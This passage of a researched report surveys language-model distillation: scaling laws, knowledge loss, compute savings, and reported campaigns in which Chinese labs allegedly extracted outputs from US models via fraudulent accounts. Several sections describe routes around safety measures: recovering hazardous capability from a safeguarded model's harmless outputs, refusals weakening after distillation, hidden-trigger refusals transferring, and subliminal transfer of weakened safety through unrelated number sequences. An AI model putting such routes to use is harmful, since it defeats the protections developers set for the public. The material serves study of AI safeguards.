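where N is the number of weights in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The second term is the student's error in imitating the teacher. It shrinks as the student grows or sees more text, and each further increase helps less than the one before. A student with unlimited size and data would match the teacher exactly.

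The factor g depends on how good the teacher is:

g(L_T) = (1 / L_T^c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

Here L̃ is the cross-entropy the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and c₀, c₁, d₁ and f₁ are constants. As the teacher improves, L_T falls, and g rises because a better teacher is harder to imitate. The exponents make g change at different rates depending on whether the teacher is weak or strong compared with the student.

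As the teacher improves, it becomes harder for the student to imitate, which can outweigh the gain. Suppose, for illustration, that using a better teacher lowers the teacher cross-entropy L_T from 2.4 to 2.2 while the imitation error rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The student's cross-entropy, the sum of the two, falls from 2.50 to 2.35. If a still better teacher lowers L_T to 2.1 but the imitation error rises to 0.28, the student's cross-entropy rises to 2.38. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

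The law matched the measured cross-entropies to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used in the fit. It has three consequences for anyone choosing a teacher:

- The teacher's size and training data matter only through its cross-entropy. Two teachers with the same score on this measure produce equally good students.
- Larger students benefit from better teachers, so the best teacher for a small student may be weaker than the best one available.
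- Distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain budget of computing, which is higher for larger students. With enough data and computing, ordinary training catches up.

Busbridge and colleagues found that a developer who has to train a teacher just to produce one student would do better to train the student directly. Distillation helps most when the developer doesn't have to train the teacher, as is the case for someone who distils another company's model. In a presentation of the work, Busbridge and colleagues said that distillation can take as little as a third of the data and computing that the best ordinary training needs.

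The law covers students that start from random weights and see the teacher's probabilities for every token of ordinary web text. Most people who distil a hosted model start with a capable open-weight model and see only the teacher's text, so they cannot use the law to predict how much of the gap to the teacher their student will close.

The capacity gap also matters less in practice than the law might suggest. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) tested it on students that learn from written reasoning. Weaker teachers sometimes produced better small students, but a much stronger teacher usually still produced the better student. On tasks where distillation did not work at all, neither the teacher's strength nor the size of the gap was useful for choosing a teacher.

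In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied why small students struggle. They gave a student the first quarter, half or three-quarters of each of 1,000 correct solutions and had it finish the rest. A student with 0.6 billion weights finished correctly 71.0% of the time, and one with 4 billion did so 91.9% of the time. On the solutions that gave the smallest model the most trouble, success rose from 48% to 85%. A student that cannot continue a correct solution will probably learn less from copying it.

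Very small students may also depend more on access to the teacher's probabilities. When Li and colleagues trained each model to match the probabilities of a somewhat larger one, the smallest gained 4.3 points on olympiad problems, while the 4-billion-weight model gained nothing.

### What changed after "The False Promise"

In 2023, several groups fine-tuned open-weight models on text from ChatGPT and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested the idea by training students of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

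Human raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, though, the students trained on a broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations did no better than their base models, and training on more data lowered some scores. The students had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without specialist knowledge missed the errors in their answers.

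Narrow imitation worked far better than broad imitation. Gudibande and colleagues produced 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, and a student trained on them came close to ChatGPT on that test. They concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either an enormous amount of imitation data or better base models.

The 800,000 samples from R1 contained about 4 billion tokens, by Epoch AI's estimate, which is more than 25 times the size of the largest dataset in the 2023 study. The Qwen models that DeepSeek used as students were also much stronger than the LLaMA models of early 2023. The data differed in content too, because R1's answers included long reasoning traces.

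Those traces seem to teach a way of working more than particular facts. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on reasoning traces with wrong answers raised its accuracy on the training questions from 13.1% to 34.6%. Training on correct traces raised it to 36.4%. If the model had only memorised the wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen.

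This helps reconcile the 2023 result with the later ones. A base model may already contain much of the mathematics needed for a contest problem but fail to use it over many steps. Traces can teach it to reason longer and check its work, but it will still lack facts it never learned.

### Facts and skills that the student loses

Distillation can leave a student with less factual knowledge than ordinary training would. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) took a student with 1 billion weights that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 60 billion more, either in the ordinary way or by matching a teacher's probabilities. Distillation improved its reasoning but slowed its learning of facts.

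The researchers traced this to the teacher's confidence. The teacher tended to be sure of the next token in mathematics and unsure in general text. At the start of the experiment, the student already knew 67% of the facts the teacher was most confident about, but only 5% of those the teacher was least confident about. On the latter, matching the teacher pushed the student towards the correct token only about half as strongly as ordinary training did.

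When the student started from random weights, it still had many easy facts to learn, and moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall. The loss of factual recall is also avoidable. He and colleagues used the teacher only for the tokens on which it was most confident and trained on the original text for the rest. With a 7-billion-weight teacher, this raised reasoning scores by 71% compared with ordinary training and lowered factual recall by one percentage point, a loss that disappeared after the student's final round of training.

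The R1 students show a similar weakness. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) tested the 32-billion-weight Qwen student on three sets of questions that depend on stored knowledge. The student did worse than a comparable model trained to reason with reinforcement learning, and sometimes worse than the Qwen models without reasoning training. In some answers it imitated self-correction without being able to find a better answer, writing "Wait" and then keeping its first guess.

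Many tests would miss such a loss. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) studied narrow fine-tuning in general, not only distillation. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 44.0% on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, but scores held steady or rose slightly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The models could still recognise facts that they no longer produced on their own.

A headline score can miss many things besides knowledge. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls distillation a "lossy projection" because training makes the student resemble the teacher only in the respects that the training data and tests cover. Two models can get the same number of answers right while one is much worse at estimating how likely it is to be wrong, handling unusual inputs, citing evidence that supports its answer or recovering from its own mistakes.

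Wang's paper gathers evidence from other work and adds no new experiments. In one example, student models that analyse computer code had accuracy similar to their teachers' on ordinary inputs. When researchers changed the input programs without altering what the programs did, the students often stopped behaving like their teachers. Under deliberate attacks, the students' performance fell by up to 285% more than their teachers'.

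These losses are serious for a company that wants to replace a general assistant with a cheaper copy, but someone who wants one narrow skill may not care that the student has become worse at trivia. The Natural Questions experiment also suggests that narrow skills are the easiest to copy.

### How much computing distillation saves

Distillation may also reduce the computing a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it could have the same effect as giving a developer several times more computing power. Epoch concluded that distillation probably narrows, but does not close, the gap between the leading laboratories and companies with about a tenth of their computing power.

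The estimate rests on three pieces of evidence. The first is the R1 students. Without distillation, a model would need several times more pre-training computing to match their GPQA scores and hundreds of times more or beyond to match their MATH scores. Epoch AI put little weight on the larger figure because it comes from a single narrow test. (It also stated that these students had learned from R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek trained them only on text, so the savings did not require access to logits.)

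The other two come from broader sets of tests. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models they came from, and people comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5 mini preferred the larger one only about 56% of the time.

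Fewer tokens, fewer weights and less computing are different savings. Epoch AI called its own evidence patchy. The factor of three from Busbridge and colleagues is consistent with that evidence, but it applies to training from scratch with full access to the teacher's probabilities.

Epoch AI also gave reasons why a developer might save less. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities. Distilled models may do well on common benchmarks but worse elsewhere. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Developers who want models that reason well in many settings probably still need to run their own reinforcement learning. A laboratory can also keep its strongest models private or offer them only to selected customers, which leaves outsiders with weaker teachers.

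## Can a student learn what the teacher refuses to say or never knew?

Whether a student can learn a forbidden capability depends on why the teacher doesn't show it. A teacher trained to refuse still has the capability, an unlearned teacher had it until its developer suppressed it, and a teacher trained on filtered data never had it.

Someone who asks a forbidden question may not be able to tell these teachers apart, since none of them gives a useful answer. But distillation mostly uses answers to other questions, which can still teach a student a great deal.

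### A teacher that refuses

Refusal training and output filters stop a model from answering particular requests but leave the rest of its ability intact. Much of that ability is general, such as reading technical text, planning a long task, calculating accurately and noticing when a result can't be right. These skills are useful in almost any field, dangerous or not, and a student model can learn them from the answers the teacher does give.

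In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's harmless outputs recovered about 40% of a measured capability gap in one hazardous field.

A provider can't easily prevent this by refusing more. A filter that judges one answer at a time would let harmless answers through, and refusing whole areas of ordinary science would drive away the model's intended users. The provider can still withhold specific facts. Since students gain reasoning more readily than facts, a teacher that refuses some questions probably makes its student more capable in a field without revealing the withheld details, though the student may already know some of them from its own pre-training.

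### Do refusals carry over to the student?

The evidence so far is that refusals transfer poorly from teacher to student, so distillation spreads little of the teacher's protection along with its skills. Distillation also often weakens the refusals a student already had.

In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) trained a Qwen student with half a billion weights on text from a teacher six times larger. As the number of teacher answers rose from 500 to 4,000, the similarity in meaning between the student's answers and the teacher's rose from 0.834 to 0.863, where 1 means identical. The share of test questions that both models answered or both refused rose only from 86.1% to 87.6%. Most of the test questions were ordinary ones that both models would answer, so agreement on sensitive questions may have been lower.

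Training a student directly on refusals can make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight models on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, in ten languages. They hoped to make the models safer, but all three gave unsafe answers more often afterwards, although the Llama model's increase could have been due to chance.

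Zhang and colleagues blame part of the damage on the teacher's more elaborate responses. An automated grader classed about a third of them as "boundary" cases, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining in a sentence. Removing the boundary cases reduced the damage and left two of the students safer than they were at the start. The students also lost 5 to 8 percentage points on school arithmetic, which suggests that the narrow training overwrote some of what they had learned earlier.

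Harmless training data can weaken refusals as well. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used everyday instructions to distill larger chat models into smaller ones from the same families. The students' original developers had already trained them to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful test prompts that got an unsafe answer before and after distillation. Budathoki and colleagues used two training set-ups, so their results appear as a range. The two studies used different tests, so their percentages are not comparable.

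| Study | Student | Training material | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Teacher's refusals | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | Teacher's refusals | 5.0 | 21.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion weights | Teacher's refusals | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Everyday instructions | 12.2 | 29.8 to 39.8 |
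| Budathoki and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | Everyday instructions | 11.6 | 14.3 to 19.6 |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | Everyday instructions | 17.7 | 17.8 to 30.8 |

Fine-tuning on the same everyday instructions without a teacher weakened the Qwen student's refusals about as much as distillation did, and the Llama student's refusals less, so the teacher is not the only cause. The set-up that most improved the students at following instructions also weakened their refusals most. Even so, every student in the table avoided giving unsafe answers to most of the harmful prompts.

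Refusal is a conditional behaviour because it appears only in response to certain kinds of request. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested how well conditional behaviour transfers by training teachers to refuse any prompt that contained a hidden trigger and answer normally otherwise. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of the triggered prompts, while students trained on the teachers' ordinary text refused about 1%. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on ordinary prompts refused 57.5% of the triggered prompts on average, and the best imitator refused 85.5%, though none of them had seen an example of the triggered refusal.

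This result may not hold for ordinary refusals, because an artificial trigger is a much simpler condition than "this request is dangerous" and the teachers and students were closely related models. If it does hold, an open-weight teacher, whose logits are available, would pass on more of its refusals than a hosted one that returns only text, unless the person training the student chose to use only the text.

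### A teacher after unlearning

Unlearning usually suppresses a capability without erasing it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* whether the suppressed capability would pass to a student.

The researchers used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. They trained one set of small models, with 100 million weights each, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. They trained another set on arithmetic and tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. For comparison, they also trained "oracle" models that had never seen the unwanted material.

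In the first experiment, researchers trained the model that knew Korean to match the oracle's probabilities until the two behaved almost identically. They did the same with a model that started from random weights, then fine-tuned all the models on Korean. The model that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, even though it had been behaving almost exactly like the oracle. The model that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle did.

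A real developer has no oracle to copy, so in their second experiment Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They suppressed the unwanted capability with three existing methods and distilled each resulting model into a new one with random initial weights. The new models resisted relearning far better than their teachers, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained only on filtered data.

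This works because distillation trains the student only to match the teacher's outputs. Unlearning leaves much of the machinery for Korean in the teacher's weights but stops it from affecting those outputs. If the teacher's output probabilities show no skill at Korean, training does not push the student to develop any.

The approach depends on how well the unlearning worked. In arithmetic, the best of the three unlearning methods left the teacher 80% accurate on addition and subtraction and 1.3% accurate on multiplication and division. The weakest left it 62% and 6.8% accurate, and the student distilled from that teacher resisted relearning less well.

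Training a student from random weights is also expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation, instead of starting again. They call this method UNDO. The student begins with the weights

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N,

where N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to discard. At α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the unlearned model, hidden capability included. At α = 1 nothing of the old model remains. At α = 0.6 the student keeps each weight at 40% of its old size, plus some noise, and then trains on the unlearned model's outputs until it has recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the permitted subjects.

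Raising α makes the student more resistant to relearning but takes more computing. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

The results were less impressive when Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to a real model, the 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2, and measured its hazardous knowledge with a standard test. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration they tried, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between safety and general ability. The researchers suspect they trained the student too little, using only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training.

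A developer can therefore use distillation as a safeguard before release. If it already plans to distil a large model into a small one, it can apply unlearning to the large model first with little extra work.

An outsider, by contrast, usually starts with a capable open-weight model instead of random weights. In the first Korean experiment, the model that had once known Korean kept its hidden ability after copying a teacher that knew none. Distilling an unlearned model therefore shouldn't give an outsider's student the suppressed capability, but it won't remove what the student already knows. The student can still learn everything the teacher does well.

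### Does tamper resistance change this?

A brief search found no experiment that distils a tamper-resistant open-weight model into an unprotected student. The published results do allow a prediction.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested models on general questions and on four-option questions about a hazardous subject, where guessing scores 25%. The table compares a model without a safeguard, the same model after a standard unlearning method called RMU, and the same model after their tamper-resistant training. The last column averages the results of their fine-tuning attacks.

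| Model | General questions | Hazardous subject | Hazardous subject after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Standard unlearning | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The two protected models differ by 30 points after attacks, which is the advantage of tamper-resistant training. Before attacks, they differ by only 3 points on the hazardous subject, and both score close to guessing. Distillation trains a student on their answers without attacking the weights, so only the smaller difference would matter. The student should learn almost nothing about the subject from either model, so tamper resistance would add little to ordinary unlearning as a defense against distillation.

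The general scores matter more to someone distilling the model. The tamper-resistant model lost 12.6 points on general questions, which makes it a worse teacher of everything else. That protects it a little, but also makes it less useful to legitimate users.

This prediction could be wrong if, for instance, tamper-resistant training changes a model's probabilities in ways that make them harder to learn from, as some defences do deliberately. A proper test would need a control student that learned from the same model without the safeguard.

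### A teacher that never learned the subject

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models and a matched unfiltered model on 550 billion tokens of text each. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. The stricter filter dropped every flagged document, while the milder one used a small classifier in the last part of training to decide which flagged documents to drop. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

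The filtered models did no better than chance on the dual-use biology that the filter targeted when they had to judge possible answers without seeing them listed as options. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, but the same training quickly undid a protection that the researchers had added after pre-training.

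Other work also found that knowledge a model never learned is harder to restore than knowledge it has unlearned. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested this on models with 1.8 billion weights, using medical text as a harmless stand-in. Compared with unlearning, restoring the knowledge took 1.5 times as much text after filtering out whole documents and 13 times as much after filtering out individual tokens. The advantage of filtering grew with model size. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that suppressed medical knowledge during pre-training. Its model, with a billion weights, needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model protected by filtering alone did.

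However, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested O'Brien and colleagues' models over a much shorter run of fine-tuning and found that the filtered model's measured advantage could vanish or reverse.

That dispute concerns fine-tuning the filtered model itself. In distillation, a filtered teacher has no knowledge of the subject to pass on, in its text or its logits. Filtering is the strongest of the three protections in this respect, because a refusing teacher still has the knowledge and might reveal it under the right prompts.

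A student can still get the missing knowledge from another source. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone given the right scientific abstract. The filtered models did well once they could read the abstract. They had not learned the facts, but they had learned to read and reason, which filtering is meant to preserve. A student of a filtered teacher would learn the same abilities and could use them on documents, search results or another model's output.

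Adding a second protection, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the forbidden subject, stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts, but no combination of protections withstood every test. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can find the right document for the model could read it themselves, so the model's extra help may be small. For hosted models, the ability to use supplied documents can be useful, because a provider could filter its model and then give trusted users access to a separate library of sensitive material.

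Filtering also does little about a model's willingness to cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering toxic text from training data did not reliably make models harder to turn towards harmful behaviour. They suspect that specific scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, while a general tendency such as rudeness or compliance doesn't depend on any particular fact. A filtered teacher could therefore still pass harmful tendencies to its student.

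Distillation also weakens O'Brien and colleagues' argument that good training data would be scarce. They noted that researchers had spent more than $200,000 making one set of data and tests about hazardous knowledge, but a capable model without the same protection could produce some similar material for less. A developer's filtering therefore protects less if comparable unfiltered models are available.

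### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In subliminal learning, unlike the cases so far, the student learns something that the teacher's answers don't show. In work released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal and trained a student on the numbers. The student then tended to name the same animal as its favourite. A student trained on such data answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" in an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

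Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point of teacher and student. A simplified version of the argument takes a few lines. Suppose that both models start with the same weights, and that giving the teacher its fondness for cats shifts its weights by a small amount d. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J d, where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the two outputs moves the student's weights by

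Δ = η Jᵀ J d,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's shift is

d · Δ = η |J d|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's shift and usually moves it some way towards it. This is true even when the input is a list of numbers unrelated to cats. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between the outputs is no longer J d, and the guarantee no longer holds.

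The guarantee covers only small changes and a shared start, but the effect can also occur where the guarantee doesn't apply. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models on number sequences and varied what each pair had in common. The table shows their results for Pythia models with 160 million weights. A run counts as a success if the student became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student. The last column gives the median rise in that probability among successful runs.

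| What teacher and student had in common | Successful runs | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same pre-trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and designs, but it was similarly weak. A shared starting point is therefore not necessary for number sequences to carry a trait, but it makes the transfer much stronger. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the effect as most consistent when both models derive from the same model.

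Sharing a starting model mattered less when the student matched the teacher's probabilities. In these tests, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in some pairs the different model was a better teacher than one derived from the student's own base. This is partly because a teacher with a preference for bears gives words for bears slightly higher probabilities everywhere, so the student is exposed to the preference even if no bear appears in the text. Removing the animal names from the comparison sharply reduced the transfer.

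Researchers disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. But Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by training all the weights of a small model. Their experiments covered only preferences for animals, trees and colours, and some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after training long enough to damage the students' language.

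Students can inherit weakened refusals in the same way. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) trained students only on harmless answers from teachers whose refusals had been weakened. Each student started from the same model as its teacher. A Qwen2.5 teacher that gave unsafe answers to 92 of 100 harmful prompts produced a student that did so for 60, compared with 6 for a control student. Llama 2 was more resistant. Its student gave unsafe answers to at most 5 prompts until the teacher answered nearly all of them, and then picked up 25% to 32% of the teacher's loss of safety. A developer that distils a model someone else has modified could therefore inherit its weaknesses, and inspecting the training text would not reveal them.

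Whether a withheld capability can leak through unrelated text is less clear. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that earlier experiments had transferred capabilities, but its example is a toy task in which a student learns to predict the output of a small network with random weights. Mansurov and colleagues tested a more realistic case. They trained a Qwen3 teacher with 1.7 billion weights on exam questions, had it write number sequences, and trained a smaller Qwen3 model on those sequences. They also trained a control student on sequences from a teacher that had not been trained on the questions.

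On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the student scored 56.3% and the control 47.4%. The teacher had trained on similar questions but not on the test questions themselves. On GPQA Diamond, the teacher scored 56.6% after training on a set that included the test questions, but the student scored 29.8% and the control 28.3%, a difference of three questions. The number sequences passed on only a small part of what the teacher had learned about this harder exam.

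The gain on school science may not be a gain in knowledge either. A teacher trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions might pass on a better way of choosing between options. The student already scored 50% before distillation. The control student's score also fell by 2.6 points, which widened the difference.

Someone distilling a hosted model usually lacks the conditions for strong subliminal learning, because providers seldom publish their leading models' starting weights and they return text without token probabilities. Someone distilling an open-weight model can often obtain a related model and can see all the logits, so more could transfer subliminally. Even then, the transfer measured so far is strong for simple preferences and weak for difficult knowledge. There is better evidence that a student can get past a teacher's refusals through general skill learned from ordinary answers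 than through subliminal learning.

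## How much have the reported distillation campaigns gained?

Since February 2026, American AI companies and US officials have accused several Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. Some have published counts of the requests, but nobody has published a measurement of how much the Chinese models improved as a result. Unlike in the experiments described so far, outside researchers don't know what these models trained on and can't test them before and after. Some US officials think distillation explains most of China's recent progress, while some researchers think it mainly gives a model a head start in new skills.

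### The first disclosures

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and it investigated with Microsoft whether DeepSeek had obtained data without permission. In a memo to the US House committee on China on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI relied on activity it had seen on its own platform, including accounts it associated with DeepSeek employees. The report doesn't give the number of queries or estimate what DeepSeek gained.

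Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to obtain Gemini's full reasoning, which Google normally summarises before showing it to users. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and reduced the risk. It named no company and attributed such attempts to researchers and private firms "all over the world", so its evidence does not point specifically to China.

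Anthropic published the first detailed numbers on 23 February, reporting that three Chinese laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. An exchange is presumably one request and Claude's answer to it. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million, which also covered data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000, which covered reasoning, grading answers against rubrics, and finding replies to politically sensitive questions that Chinese censors would accept.

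Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in these attributions, which it based on internet addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. Other companies had seen some of the same activity. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

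This is fairly specific evidence about who sent the requests, although outsiders cannot check it because the logs are private. It is much less informative about what the laboratories did with the answers.

### Alibaba and the September counts

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the US Senate Banking Committee, accusing Alibaba of the largest known campaign against it. Anthropic alleged that the campaign used almost 25,000 accounts for over 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

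Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a wider review of abuse, reported over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. This period overlaps with that of the earlier count, so the two figures cannot be added. If both counts are complete, Alibaba must have averaged over 2 million exchanges a day in the eight weeks after 5 June, which is possible because Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic may also have linked some of the earlier traffic to Alibaba only after it sent the letter.

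The table sets the September counts beside those from February.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | none reported | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
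| Xiaomi | none reported | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no new count | |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its entire February count.

Many of these exchanges may never have become training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed its answers back to the customers, who believed they were using a Chinese model. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of them for training. Zhipu made over 3 million requests in ten days, most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Xiaomi had Claude rebuild coding environments and judge answers.

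Anthropic describes Alibaba's use of the data more fully, saying the company turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning examples for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That is plausible, since published experiments have produced large gains from far less data. But Anthropic gives no scores, sample sizes or description of the student model, so readers can't tell how large the uplift was.

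### The US government's advisory

The US government made the same accusation in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a far more detailed joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. All of these companies except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's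 September report, in which Anthropic additionally accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime.

The agencies conclude that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They base this on "the sheer scale of these campaigns and their sophistication", which is evidence of the companies' effort but not of what they gained. They also write that the companies see much shorter development times and lower costs, but give no figures for either in their summary.

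In the advisory, the agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, which may explain part of the mismatch, but the list can't describe how the company built the original R1.

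The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

### What Chinese documents show

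All the evidence above comes from the American side. In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review, which appeared in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes Chinese researchers openly reporting that they trained models on answers from American ones.

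In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model to assemble 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. Researchers at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material before training smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan describes using GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate several AI agents.

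These papers show that the practice is common without relying on anyone's access logs. But the projects they describe are much smaller than the alleged campaigns, and published research may have little to do with how a company trains its main model. In the government documents, China encourages distillation in general to make AI cheap enough for industry, but does not tell companies to distil American models.

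### How the volume compares with known training sets

Anthropic's February announcement gives the number of exchanges in the campaigns but not their length. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought this was enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. The fine-tuning data for the institute's Olmo 3, by comparison, contained 20 billion tokens.

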